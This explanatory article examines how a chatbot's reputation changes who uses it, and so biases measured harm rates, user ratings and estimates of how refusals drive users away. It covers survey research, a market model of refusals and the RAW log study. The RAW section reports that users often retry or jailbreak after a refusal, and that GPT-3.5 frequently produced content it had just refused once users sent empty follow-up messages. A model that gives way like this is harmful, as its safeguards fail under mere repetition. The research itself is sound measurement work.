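# How a deployed AI model's reputation changes who its evaluations and feedback measure

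## Who gets measured when people choose whether to use a model

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test a model before release on fixed sets of questions. After release, they learn about it from users' conversation logs, complaints, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They also collect preference data, which are human judgments of which responses are better or acceptable, and organise red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. All of these sources except the fixed questions depend on people choosing to take part.

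People decide whether to use a model based partly on its reputation, meaning what they already believe about its behaviour from others' reports, the news or their own earlier use. If a chatbot is known for refusing requests, people with awkward medical questions may take them elsewhere. A figure such as "1.3% of users came to harm" therefore depends on who uses the model as well as how it behaves, and it can change when only the users have changed.

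### From hearing of a system to leaving a record

A person enters the data only after hearing of the system, trying it, bringing it a question on which it could do some harm, continuing to use it, perhaps rating an answer, and leaving a record that the developer keeps. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes a shorter version of this path for online questionnaires. People must first know that the survey exists and then decide to fill it in, and the researcher controls neither step. The participation probability is the chance that a given person or conversation enters the data. It is the product of the chances at each stage, so modest differences compound. Someone with an 80% chance of passing each of six stages has about a 26% chance of entering the data, while someone with a 60% chance at each stage has less than a 5% chance.

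Many people drop out at the second stage. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, which found that 51% never use a chatbot, ranging from 34% of those under 30 to 77% of those 65 and older. Among these non-users, 79% gave worry about their personal information as a reason and 76% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. Both reasons are beliefs about how chatbots behave. But even more non-users (83%) said they were simply not interested, and respondents chose from five reasons the survey listed. The answers show that a poor reputation and non-use go together, but show much less clearly that a poor reputation causes non-use. They are also about chatbots in general rather than any particular model.

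The best recent example for a single product is the dispute of early 2026 over military use of AI. Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon and lost its contract, while OpenAI made a deal. Claude then reached first place in US app downloads, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) used data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower to report that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, on February 28. The news was about the two companies' conduct, and neither chatbot had changed how it answered. ChatGPT's daily US users fell only 2% that Saturday compared with the previous week. They fell 13% from Friday, but that figure includes any weekend effect. Download counts also don't show which users left, which is what matters for a harm rate.

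Choosing to ask a model a sensitive question is a separate decision from choosing to use it, and people can use one every day without ever asking such a question. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, while a quarter or less use them for medical advice. Some of that gap exists because fewer people need medical advice. Some of it may come from people who expect a refusal or don't want a record of their question. In the logs, these people look the same as satisfied users with ordinary needs.

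Whether people stay depends on their own experience, which also shapes the reputation they give a platform. In their eBay study *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis argued that buyers may judge a whole platform by a single transaction. Buyers who have a bad experience tend to leave for good and, according to a summary of the research in Chicago Booth Review (2015), they also fail to report the problem. Both the ratings and the later customer base therefore leave out the buyers with the worst experiences.

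Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. On the Saturday of the Pentagon news, one-star App Store reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% and five-star reviews fell by half, according to Lee's figures. At the last stage, users who distrust a company's handling of data can delete their conversations or opt out of sharing them, where the product allows it, and the developer then can't study those conversations.

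Two groups of people missing from the data should be distinguished. A deterred user is someone who would have used a system but stayed away, or left, because of what they heard or experienced. A third party is someone affected by another person's use without using the system themselves, such as the subject of a photograph that a stranger alters. Better recruitment of users could in principle bring deterred users into the data, but it would not capture third parties, whose injuries should be counted against a different denominator.

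### Four terms for missing people

Selection bias is error that arises when the people or conversations observed differ systematically from those one wants to know about. Researchers who study causes often use the term more narrowly. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, for example, reserves it for cases where both the supposed cause and the outcome, or things correlated with them, affect who is in the sample. The broader, descriptive sense is the relevant one for a harm rate.

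Attrition is the loss of people from a user base or a study over time. Survivorship bias is the selection bias that results from studying only those who stayed. Attrition doesn't always cause this bias. If people leave for reasons unrelated to harm, the rate of harm among those who stay is still a fair estimate.

Whether missing data distort a result depends on why they are missing. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*, describe the three standard categories. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of absence is unrelated to anything of interest. They are missing at random when that chance depends only on things the analyst has recorded, such as age. They are missing not at random when it depends on something the analyst cannot see, such as the quantity being measured. A chatbot's ratings fall into this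 last category if its unhappy users rate more often than its happy ones.

### The size and direction of the error

A short identity ties these ideas together. Give each person in the population of interest a harm value (1 if they come to harm, 0 if not) and a participation probability. Then, in a large sample,

observed harm rate − true harm rate = Cov(harm, participation) ÷ mean participation probability

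where Cov is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. The derivation takes two lines. The observed rate is the average of harm times participation, divided by average participation. Subtract the true rate, put both terms over the same denominator, and the numerator is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance. Bethlehem gives the same formula for any quantity a self-selected survey might measure.

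The error in the measured rate of harm has the same sign as the covariance between people's risk of harm and their chance of appearing in the data. A reputation for strictness may drive away people with risky needs. The people most likely to come to harm are then the least likely to appear in the data, so the covariance is negative and the measured rate falls below the true one. A reputation for permissiveness may attract risky requests, which makes the covariance positive and pushes the measured rate up. Neither pattern always holds. For example, anxious parents might choose the strict system for a vulnerable child, in which case strictness would raise the measured rate.

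Sample size enters the formula only through the share of the population that takes part, so a million conversations are a small sample if they come from a billion. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) makes this explicit in a version that replaces each person's chance of taking part with whether they did. In that version, the error is the product of three terms: the correlation between being recorded and the quantity measured, the square root of (N − n)/n for a sample of n from a population of N, and the standard deviation of that quantity in the population.

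Bethlehem calculated the largest possible bias of a 2006 Dutch web survey that anyone could join. About 170,000 people took part, or 1.3% of the country's adults. The bias could be as large as 8.61 standard deviations of whatever the survey measured, compared with 0.65 for a random-sample survey with a 70% response rate. Bias gets that large only if participation correlates perfectly with the answer, and actual errors are usually far smaller. A low response rate does not by itself make a survey biased, as the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) stressed. A compilation of 59 studies found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias.

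### An example with 10,000 people

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people try a system. Of these, 9,000 have ordinary needs, and 1% of them come to harm. The other 1,000 have sensitive needs, and 10% of them come to harm. Word then spreads that the system is unhelpful on sensitive subjects, and 90% of the first group keep using it but only 30% of the second group do.

| | Ordinary needs | Sensitive needs | Everyone |
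|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Came to harm | 90 | 100 | 190 (1.9%) |
| Stayed | 8,100 | 300 | 8,400 |
| Came to harm and stayed | 81 | 30 | 111 (1.3%) |
| Harm count after weighting | 81 ÷ 0.9 = 90 | 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 | 190 |

An analyst who looks only at the 8,400 remaining users finds a harm rate of 1.3%, while the rate among everyone who tried the system was 1.9%, even though the model is the same. The identity gives this gap exactly, since dividing the covariance of −0.00486 by the mean participation probability of 0.84 gives −0.58 percentage points. If the staying rates were reversed, so that 30% of the ordinary group and 90% of the sensitive group remained, the same model would have a measured rate of 117 in 3,600, or 3.25%.

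In the last row of the table, inverse-probability weighting corrects the error by counting each remaining person as one divided by their probability of participating. A remaining user with sensitive needs had a 30% chance of staying and so counts as 3.33 people, while one with ordinary needs had a 90% chance and counts as 1.11. Metten and colleagues describe this as respondents carrying the weight of the non-respondents.

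The repair works in this example because the analyst knows each person's group and each group's correct staying rate, and because people within a group were equally likely to stay whether or not they were harmed. The last assumption is the hardest to believe. Suppose instead that only 10 of the 100 harmed people in the sensitive group stayed, along with 290 of the 900 others. The group's staying rate is still 30%, and the weights still add up to 10,000 people, so these totals don't reveal the problem. But the weighted harm count is now 90 + 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 123, when the true count is 190.

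Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found the same weakness in a simulation, reported in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public set of rated language-model responses, hid most of the ratings, and tried to recover the true share of good answers, which was 62%. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the same method gave an estimate of 38%.

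Weighting can correct much of the bias when good outside information is available. UK Biobank, a large health study, invited 9.2 million people, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the population invited. Weighting raised the volunteers' figure to 8.5%. This improvement was partly to be expected, because self-reported health was one of the traits used to calculate the weights. The correction also required census records covering the people who had declined, and few AI developers have comparable data on people who avoid their products.

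Weighting also requires every person to have some chance of appearing in the data, because nobody in the data can represent a group that has no chance of participating. Studying people who would never open the app therefore takes other methods, such as follow-up surveys or bounds on how high the unseen rate could be.

### Older versions of the problem

Survey statisticians faced this problem earlier, as non-response, and found that demographic corrections have limits. The National Research Council reported that people who do volunteer work answer surveys more often than people who do not, and that the difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments cannot remove it. A campaign can also change who takes part. Bethlehem describes a Dutch book prize decided by an open web vote in 2005. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not on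 the list of nominees, after Bible societies and Christian media had urged people to vote for it.

Economists met this problem when studying wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. James Heckman's selection model, from the 1970s, has one equation for whether a person appears in the data and another for the outcome. It allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated, while simple weighting assumes they are not. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applies a model of this type to surveys with ranked answers and uses the estimated correlation to infer how nonrespondents would have answered. This requires assumptions about how the unexplained parts are distributed, which can't be checked without the missing answers.

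Research on product reviews is even closer to the case of AI, because reviews both record reputation and create it. Li and Hitt, in *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, used Amazon book reviews to study the effects of early buyers having different tastes from later ones. Readers may not correct for this difference, and may buy a book because people with different tastes praised it. The first users of a new chatbot are not a random sample either.

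### When the rate among current users is the right one

The 1.3% rate is still correct for the 8,400 people who kept using the system in the example, 111 of whom came to harm. An operator deciding how many support staff those users need, or which fault to fix first for them, should use that rate. Reweighting it to include people who have left would give a worse answer.

The measured rate becomes misleading when it is used to answer other questions. An operator that compares this quarter's 1.3% with last quarter's 1.9% and credits a safety update has mistaken the departure of sensitive users for an improvement in the system. A comparison between two companies' systems has the same flaw if one has a stricter reputation and users with less sensitive needs. So does a forecast for new users. A health service that offered the system to all its patients would bring back the kinds of needs that current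 users no longer have, so it should plan for a rate closer to the sensitive group's 10%. For people who never tried the system, the "true" rate is hypothetical, because it describes the harm they would experience if they used it. Staying away protects them from that harm, but they may also miss out on help they needed.

An operator cannot settle these questions by surveying its own users more carefully. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), an account of surveys run inside a software product, acknowledges that such surveys cannot sample non-adopters and over-sample the most active users. About 0.6% of those invited replied.

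## How people choose between strict and permissive assistants

A survey covering several assistants can show who uses each one, which no single company's logs can do. In June 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used at least one AI assistant in the past month. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

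Zou, who works at the company Profound, weighted the answers to match the age and education of US AI users, which she estimated from Pew's adoption rates and census data. Weighting them to match all US adults instead would have lowered ChatGPT's share from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%, because it would have given extra weight to the kinds of people who mostly don't use AI.

| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
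|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini (Google) | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Grok (xAI) | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% |

Of the people who had heard of Claude, about 43% had used it in the past month, compared with 87% for ChatGPT. Reputation may explain some of that difference, but people don't always choose their own assistant. Only 28% of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan paid for it themselves, and the rest got theirs through an employer or school.

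People also use the assistants for different work. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, despite its 7% share overall. Its main users had an average age of 33, against 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Comparing harm per conversation between Claude and Gemini would therefore mean comparing younger people, many of them writing code, with older people asking everyday questions. Claude's popularity for coding seems to reflect a reputation for quality more than one for strictness, but it still distorts the comparison.

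An assistant's mix of conversations can also change without any users leaving. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. Someone who expects one chatbot to refuse a question can ask another and return to the first for spreadsheet work, and the first company still counts that person as an active user.

### Does trust come before use or after it?

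Zou also asked people which providers they trusted most. Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users and 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. This gap of 35 percentage points was the largest for any assistant. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points. Among non-users, 54% put ChatGPT in their top three and 60% put Gemini there. Zou concludes that people come to trust smaller providers by using them, but trust larger ones because their brands are well known.

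But the same gap would appear if using Claude changed nobody's mind and people who already trusted it were more likely to choose it. By Zou's figures, about 56% of everyone who had heard of Claude would then trust it, and 58% of the people who trusted it would use it, compared with 23% of those who didn't. People who trusted Claude would therefore be about two and a half times as likely to use it, which is plausible for a product that people tell private things.

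The definition of a user may further widen the gap between users and non-users. If a non-user is anyone who hasn't used Claude in the past month, the group includes people who tried it, disliked it and stopped using it. The survey also took place less than four months after the Pentagon dispute, and anyone who installed Claude because they admired Anthropic's position trusted it before they used it.

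In Zou's head-to-head comparison, 59% of the 592 respondents who ranked both providers put Claude above ChatGPT, but these people had also chosen which assistants to try, so the result doesn't settle the matter either. Zou acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't show whether using a product raises trust in it or whether people who already trust a product choose to use it. A trial that gave randomly chosen people access to Claude could distinguish these explanations, as could a study that followed people from before their first use.

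If using an assistant makes people trust it, current users' opinions are a reasonable guide to what newcomers will come to think. But if people use it because they already trust it, current users are the people most disposed to like it, and a school or hospital that gives it to everyone should expect a less favorable response.

### Choosing an assistant for what it allows

More direct evidence that people seek out permissive assistants comes from a much weaker sample. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit communities and professional networks. Respondents rated nine possible reasons for adopting each assistant. Grok stood out for its content policy, Claude for answer quality, ChatGPT for its interface, and DeepSeek for word-of-mouth recommendations.

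Only 35 people in the main sample used Grok, and just six said they had switched to it as their main assistant. Five of the six came from ChatGPT, but so did 11 of the 14 who switched to Claude. Since most people start with ChatGPT, these numbers are weak evidence about whether users left because of its rules. The survey does show that some people say they choose an assistant partly for what it permits.

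An experiment on political fact-checking shows that a description alone can lead people with different politics to choose different assistants. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, let 293 US adults choose between two chatbots based on the news outlets each would consult. Both ran on the same model, GPT-5.1, with different sources and political instructions. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

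These people chose before using either bot, so experience with the bots could not have produced the pattern. The sorting was also lopsided, so the two bots' average users would not be mirror images of each other. However, the researchers supplied the descriptions of the bots, which differed in political slant rather than in willingness to answer risky questions. He and colleagues also cite preliminary work outside the laboratory, which found that Republicans on the social network X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks.

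Reputation may matter more when a question is sensitive. Zou had respondents choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. People would pay $9.45 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations about tasks they considered not sensitive, and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. These are stated preferences rather than purchases, but they suggest that a rumour about who reads the logs would drive away sensitive conversations before ordinary ones. Roughly 60% of respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so rumours could influence what they believe.

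### A market model of refusals

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) examined strictness itself in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, using votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer under hidden names, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the names (Caoui, 2025, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*).

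From these votes, Kireyev and Vitorino estimated a discrete-choice model. Models of this kind give each option a utility, a number for how much a person values it, and assume that people pick the option with the highest one. Part of the utility depends on things the researcher can measure, such as whether the model refused, and the rest is random. In the simplest version, the logit, the chance of choosing A over B is

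e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

where V is the measured part of each utility. The researcher looks for the values that best reproduce the votes. Kireyev and Vitorino's model covers two decisions: whether to send a risky prompt at all, and which model offers the best answer given that it might refuse.

Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more often. These refusals allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. When they simulated a rule imposing the same moderation policy on every model, they found that the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary models.

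In a made-up example, an answer from a strict assistant is worth 2, an answer from a permissive one is worth 1, and a refusal is worth nothing. Neither assistant refuses ordinary prompts, which make up four-fifths of the total. The strict assistant refuses 70% of risky prompts and the permissive one refuses 10%, so the expected value of sending a risky prompt is 0.6 with the strict assistant and 0.9 with the permissive one. If a uniform rule then makes both refuse 70% of risky prompts, and people send the same prompts as before, the permissive assistant's expected value on those prompts falls to 0.3.

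| | Different policies | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict assistant's share of all prompts | 67% | 70% |
| Strict assistant's share of risky prompts | 43% | 57% |
| Risky prompts as a share of the strict assistant's traffic | 12.7% | 16.4% |
| Risky prompts as a share of the permissive assistant's traffic | 34.8% | 28.3% |

Before the rule, the share of prompts that are risky is nearly three times as high for the permissive assistant as for the strict one. The rule then raises the strict assistant's share of risky traffic by more than a quarter, although its answers and policy haven't changed. A company in that position could see its harm rate rise because a competitor had become stricter.

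The market shares in Kireyev and Vitorino's work also come from a model. Nobody observed a person leaving a strict assistant for a permissive one. Because LMArena hides the assistants' names, reputation plays no part in the votes. Voters react to answers they can see, whereas someone choosing an app must guess how it will answer. An assistant that stopped refusing medical questions last month, for example, may keep its old reputation and its old users for a year. To estimate market shares from votes, a researcher therefore has to assume something about what people know and how they choose.

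The other assumption, about how people choose, can make a large difference. Caoui estimated from LMArena votes that the benefit to each user grew between July 2024 and July 2025 by 38% if people pick the best model for every question, and by 54% if they commit to one company.

Other evidence supports the model's premise that refusals put people off. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found that voters on the same site penalise refusals made on ethical grounds, though less when the prompt is highly sensitive. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated from chat logs that a refusal makes users of some models less likely to send another message. Neither result shows that refusals make people switch products.

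Proprietary models aren't always stricter than open ones. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that compared models' openness on contested social and political issues, ranked the proprietary Grok 4 as the most open. The most restrictive were Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, two open-weight models (ones anyone can download) that frequently refused politically sensitive topics. A model can be permissive about one subject and strict about another, so people with different needs may make opposite choices between proprietary and open models.

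### New arrivals on Claude.ai

The mix of conversations people have with Claude can change within a few months. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared a sample of conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 with one from November 2025. On Claude.ai, the company's consumer website, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The average value of a task, measured by the average wage of the US workers who do it, fell from $49.3 to $47.9 an hour.

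Anthropic offers several explanations. Students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample. Coding was moving from the website to the company's API, which software uses to connect to Claude. Simple questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, were becoming more common. A rise in sign-ups beginning around February also brought in more casual users.

The school calendar alone could account for about three of the seven points by which the share of personal use rose. Suppose that 100 conversations from November include 35 personal ones and 19 about coursework. If eight of the coursework conversations disappear, coursework falls to 11 out of 92, or 12%, and personal use rises to 35 out of 92, or 38%, with no increase in the number of personal conversations.

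New users probably account for only part of the remainder. In February, even people who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, which is above the November average for all users. These longer-standing users had apparently either changed how they used Claude or moved their coding elsewhere.

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, around the time of the February sample, so these figures don't separate a change of users from a change of model. They do show that the mix of conversations can shift enough in three months to change a safety metric noticeably. If 0.2% of personal conversations and 0.05% of all others led to harm, the move from 35% to 42% personal use would raise the overall rate of harm by about a tenth, even if each kind of conversation stayed as safe as before.

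Anthropic doesn't report why new users signed up, so we don't know whether reputation brought them. The sample ended 16 days before the jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, so the surge after the Pentagon dispute couldn't have affected it. Claude.ai's audience kept growing afterwards. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate from the analytics firm Semrush of 722 million visits in March 2026, up from an earlier monthly figure of 288 million. One person can make many visits, but February's mix of uses may already have been out of date by April.

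### After Replika removed erotic role-play

The AI companion app Replika is a rare case in which a chatbot became stricter and its users noticed at once. In 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after the change. Afterwards, users expressed more sadness, used more words associated with mental health problems, directed more anger and disgust at the company, and mentioned refunds more often.

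Mentions of refunds are that study's closest measure of people leaving, but they're a loose one, because some people who ask for their money back stay and many who leave never ask. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a service that gets worse: exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Reddit posts measure voice, while a harm rate among remaining users depends on exit. The study's comparison omits people who quietly deleted Replika, but it counts someone many times if they complained every day for a month and kept the app. The study was also correlational, so it can't establish that the update caused the whole change in tone.

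OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o produced similar evidence. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it from the app on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. In the posts, users explain why they wanted the model back, but Wu did not count how many people cancelled or moved to a competitor. The sample also favors people who cared enough to campaign, because it includes only posts with the hashtag.

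People who selected GPT-4o could also get answers from a different model. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who chose GPT-4o for its manner in such conversations might then get another model's answers in them. An analyst who sorted the logs by selected model would wrongly attribute those answers to GPT-4o.

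There are actual counts of users' movement during the Pentagon dispute, though the dispute involved no change in either chatbot. From 28 February to 3 March, ChatGPT's average daily uninstall rate in the US was 200% higher than over the previous 30 days, according to Lee. Republic World (2026), using the same Sensor Tower data, reported that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. These figures cover only apps, and someone who deletes ChatGPT from a phone can still use it in a browser.

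## What users do after a model refuses

The uninstall counts from the Pentagon dispute show people leaving a chatbot but contain no information about refusals. Chat logs record refusals and what the user did next, though they seldom show whether the user ever came back.

Re-engagement, meaning whether the user sends another message after the model's response, is the easiest behavior to measure from a log. Comparing re-engagement after refusals and after ordinary answers exaggerates how many users refusals drive away, because models mostly refuse unusual prompts. Someone who types an insult to see what happens, for example, may leave after any reply. Kireyev designed a method called RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild") to separate the effect of the refusal from that of the prompt.

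### The same prompt, refused and answered

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt another time. One log of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo contains ten copies of a request for a cartoon episode in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine and complied with one. The wording was identical, so chance decided which copy got the answer, as it decides who gets the drug in a randomised clinical trial. Researchers call this kind of accidental randomisation a natural experiment.

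An operator could run a real trial instead, but its model would have to answer risky prompts that the operator's own policy requires it to refuse. Many businesses also rent their model from another company and can't change when it refuses. RAW needs only existing logs.

Kireyev applied it to 354,127 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections that researchers gathered by offering free access to chatbots. A language model labelled the first response in each conversation as a refusal or not, and a second model agreed with it on 89% of responses. Another program turned each opening prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. OpenAI's moderation tool scored how likely each prompt was to contain harmful material. Kireyev kept only prompts that scored above 0.01, because harmless prompts score close to zero. The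 outcome was whether the user sent a second message, even an empty one.

The most direct analysis matches each refused conversation with an answered one whose prompt has a similar embedding and moderation score, then compares how often users continued the conversation in each case. But matching discards most of the data. For the open model Vicuna-13b, 537 refusals produced only 61 pairs.

Kireyev's main estimates therefore come from a doubly robust estimator, which uses every conversation. It relies on two predictions made from the embedding and the score: *m*, the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered, and *e*, the chance that the model refuses. If *Y* is 1 when the user sent another message and 0 otherwise, then

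effect of refusal = [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of (e ÷ (1 − e)) × (Y − m)] ÷ number of refused conversations

The sum over refused conversations compares what those users did with what *m* predicts they would have done after an answer. The sum over answered conversations compares *m*'s predictions with what users actually did after an answer, and gives the most weight to prompts the model was likely to refuse.

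A made-up example with 200 risky prompts shows why this works.

| | Harsher prompts | Milder prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Answered | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Users who continued after a refusal | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Users who continued after an answer | 20% | 50% | 44% |

A refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points for both kinds of prompt. The raw comparison in the last column shows a drop of 28 points because most refused prompts were harsher, and people who send harsher prompts tend to leave anyway.

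Now suppose the prediction *m* is poor, at 40% for everybody. The estimated effect from the refused conversations is then 16 − 40 = −24 points. But among the answered conversations, people with harsher prompts continued 20 points less often than predicted, and each of them counts 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times. People with milder prompts continued 10 points more often than predicted, and each counts only a quarter. The weighted errors average −14 points. Subtracting that from −24 gives −10, the right answer. If *m* had been right and *e* wrong, the errors would have averaged zero whatever their weights, and the answer would still have been −10. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it needs only one of the two predictions to be right.

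The estimate can't correct for something that both the embedding and the score miss. Suppose the model recognised jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its restrictions, by some marker that the embedding didn't capture. If people who send jailbreaks also tend to leave early, the estimate would wrongly count their leaving as an effect of the refusal. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would need to be to overturn the matched comparisons. For six of the 13 most precisely measured combinations of model and log, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. A weaker factor could overturn some of the others, and the rest have too few informative pairs to tell.

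### What a refusal cost in each log

Kireyev's estimates for those 13 combinations are below. WildChat appears twice for some models because Kireyev took one sample of general traffic and another containing only risky prompts.

| Model | Log | Change in the chance of another message (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
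| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
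| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the top seven rows, refusals clearly made people 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six rows show no clear effect. Adjusting for the prompt greatly changed some of those six estimates. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts.

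The results also depend somewhat on which refusal labels are used. With the second model's labels alone, the losses for the three GPT-4 versions shrank to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points, and the loss for Vicuna-13b was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The loss fell with each GPT-4 version, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. On the riskiest tenth of prompts, the model refused 11% of the time in the March 2023 version, 42% in November and 26% in January 2024, so fewer refusals can't explain the drop. Later versions may have refused more tactfully. But the users had also changed, since the first version's conversations date from April to June 2023 and the last version's from January to May 2024. People who couldn't stand refusals may have given up on the site by then, leaving users who minded them less. The intervals for the three versions also overlap, so chance may account for part of the trend.

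The GPT-4o results are better evidence that the effect of a refusal depends on the users, because Kireyev measured the same version on the same website over overlapping months. The drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in the risky sample. Both figures cover only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, so they don't compare harmless questions with dangerous ones, and the intervals again overlap. If the difference is real, a company can't predict the effect of refusing from the model alone. It also can't assume that its own figure will stay accurate, because a change in reputation that brings in different users would change the effect of each refusal.

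GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model whose users appeared clearly more likely to continue after a refusal, because many of them kept trying. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated the refused request or tried to get around the refusal. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups. These made the model respond again, and in a spot check it frequently produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent increase in continuation fell from 7.0 points in the original matched pairs to 1.9.

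Repeat users can easily make a result look more certain than it is. In that log, about three-quarters of the conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Treating every conversation as independent would have given an interval from +6.0 to +10.3, which seems to rule out zero. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error more than six times as large.

The effect of a refusal is hardest to estimate for the strictest models, which are also the most likely to have earned a reputation for strictness. When a model refuses a prompt every time, there is no answered conversation to compare with the refused ones. When it refuses 95% of the time, each answered conversation counts 19 times in the formula, so a few unusual users can change the result substantially. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the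 predicted chance of refusal was above 90%. Kireyev's estimate for this model was a loss of 24.5 points, with an interval from 36.1 to 12.9, which was too wide for the main results. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model that refused about half of its risky prompts, had an interval from a loss of 53.4 points to a gain of 3.2.

### Leaving a conversation and leaving a product

A user who sends another message after a refusal hasn't necessarily forgiven it. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal were retries or rewordings of the request, and about 20% were jailbreaks or other attempts to escalate. Jailbreaks made up 6.5% of messages after an ordinary answer. Complaints were also eight times as common after refusals. Kireyev argues that the loss of satisfied users is therefore at least as large as the measured loss of all users.

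A user who abandons a conversation may still be using the chatbot. One person in the GPT-3.5 log pasted the same jailbreak into two conversations, dropped the one where the model refused, and continued the one where it complied. RAW counts the dropped conversation as lost to a refusal, though the person kept using the chatbot. Such repeats are common. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of matched pairs were two conversations from the same internet address.

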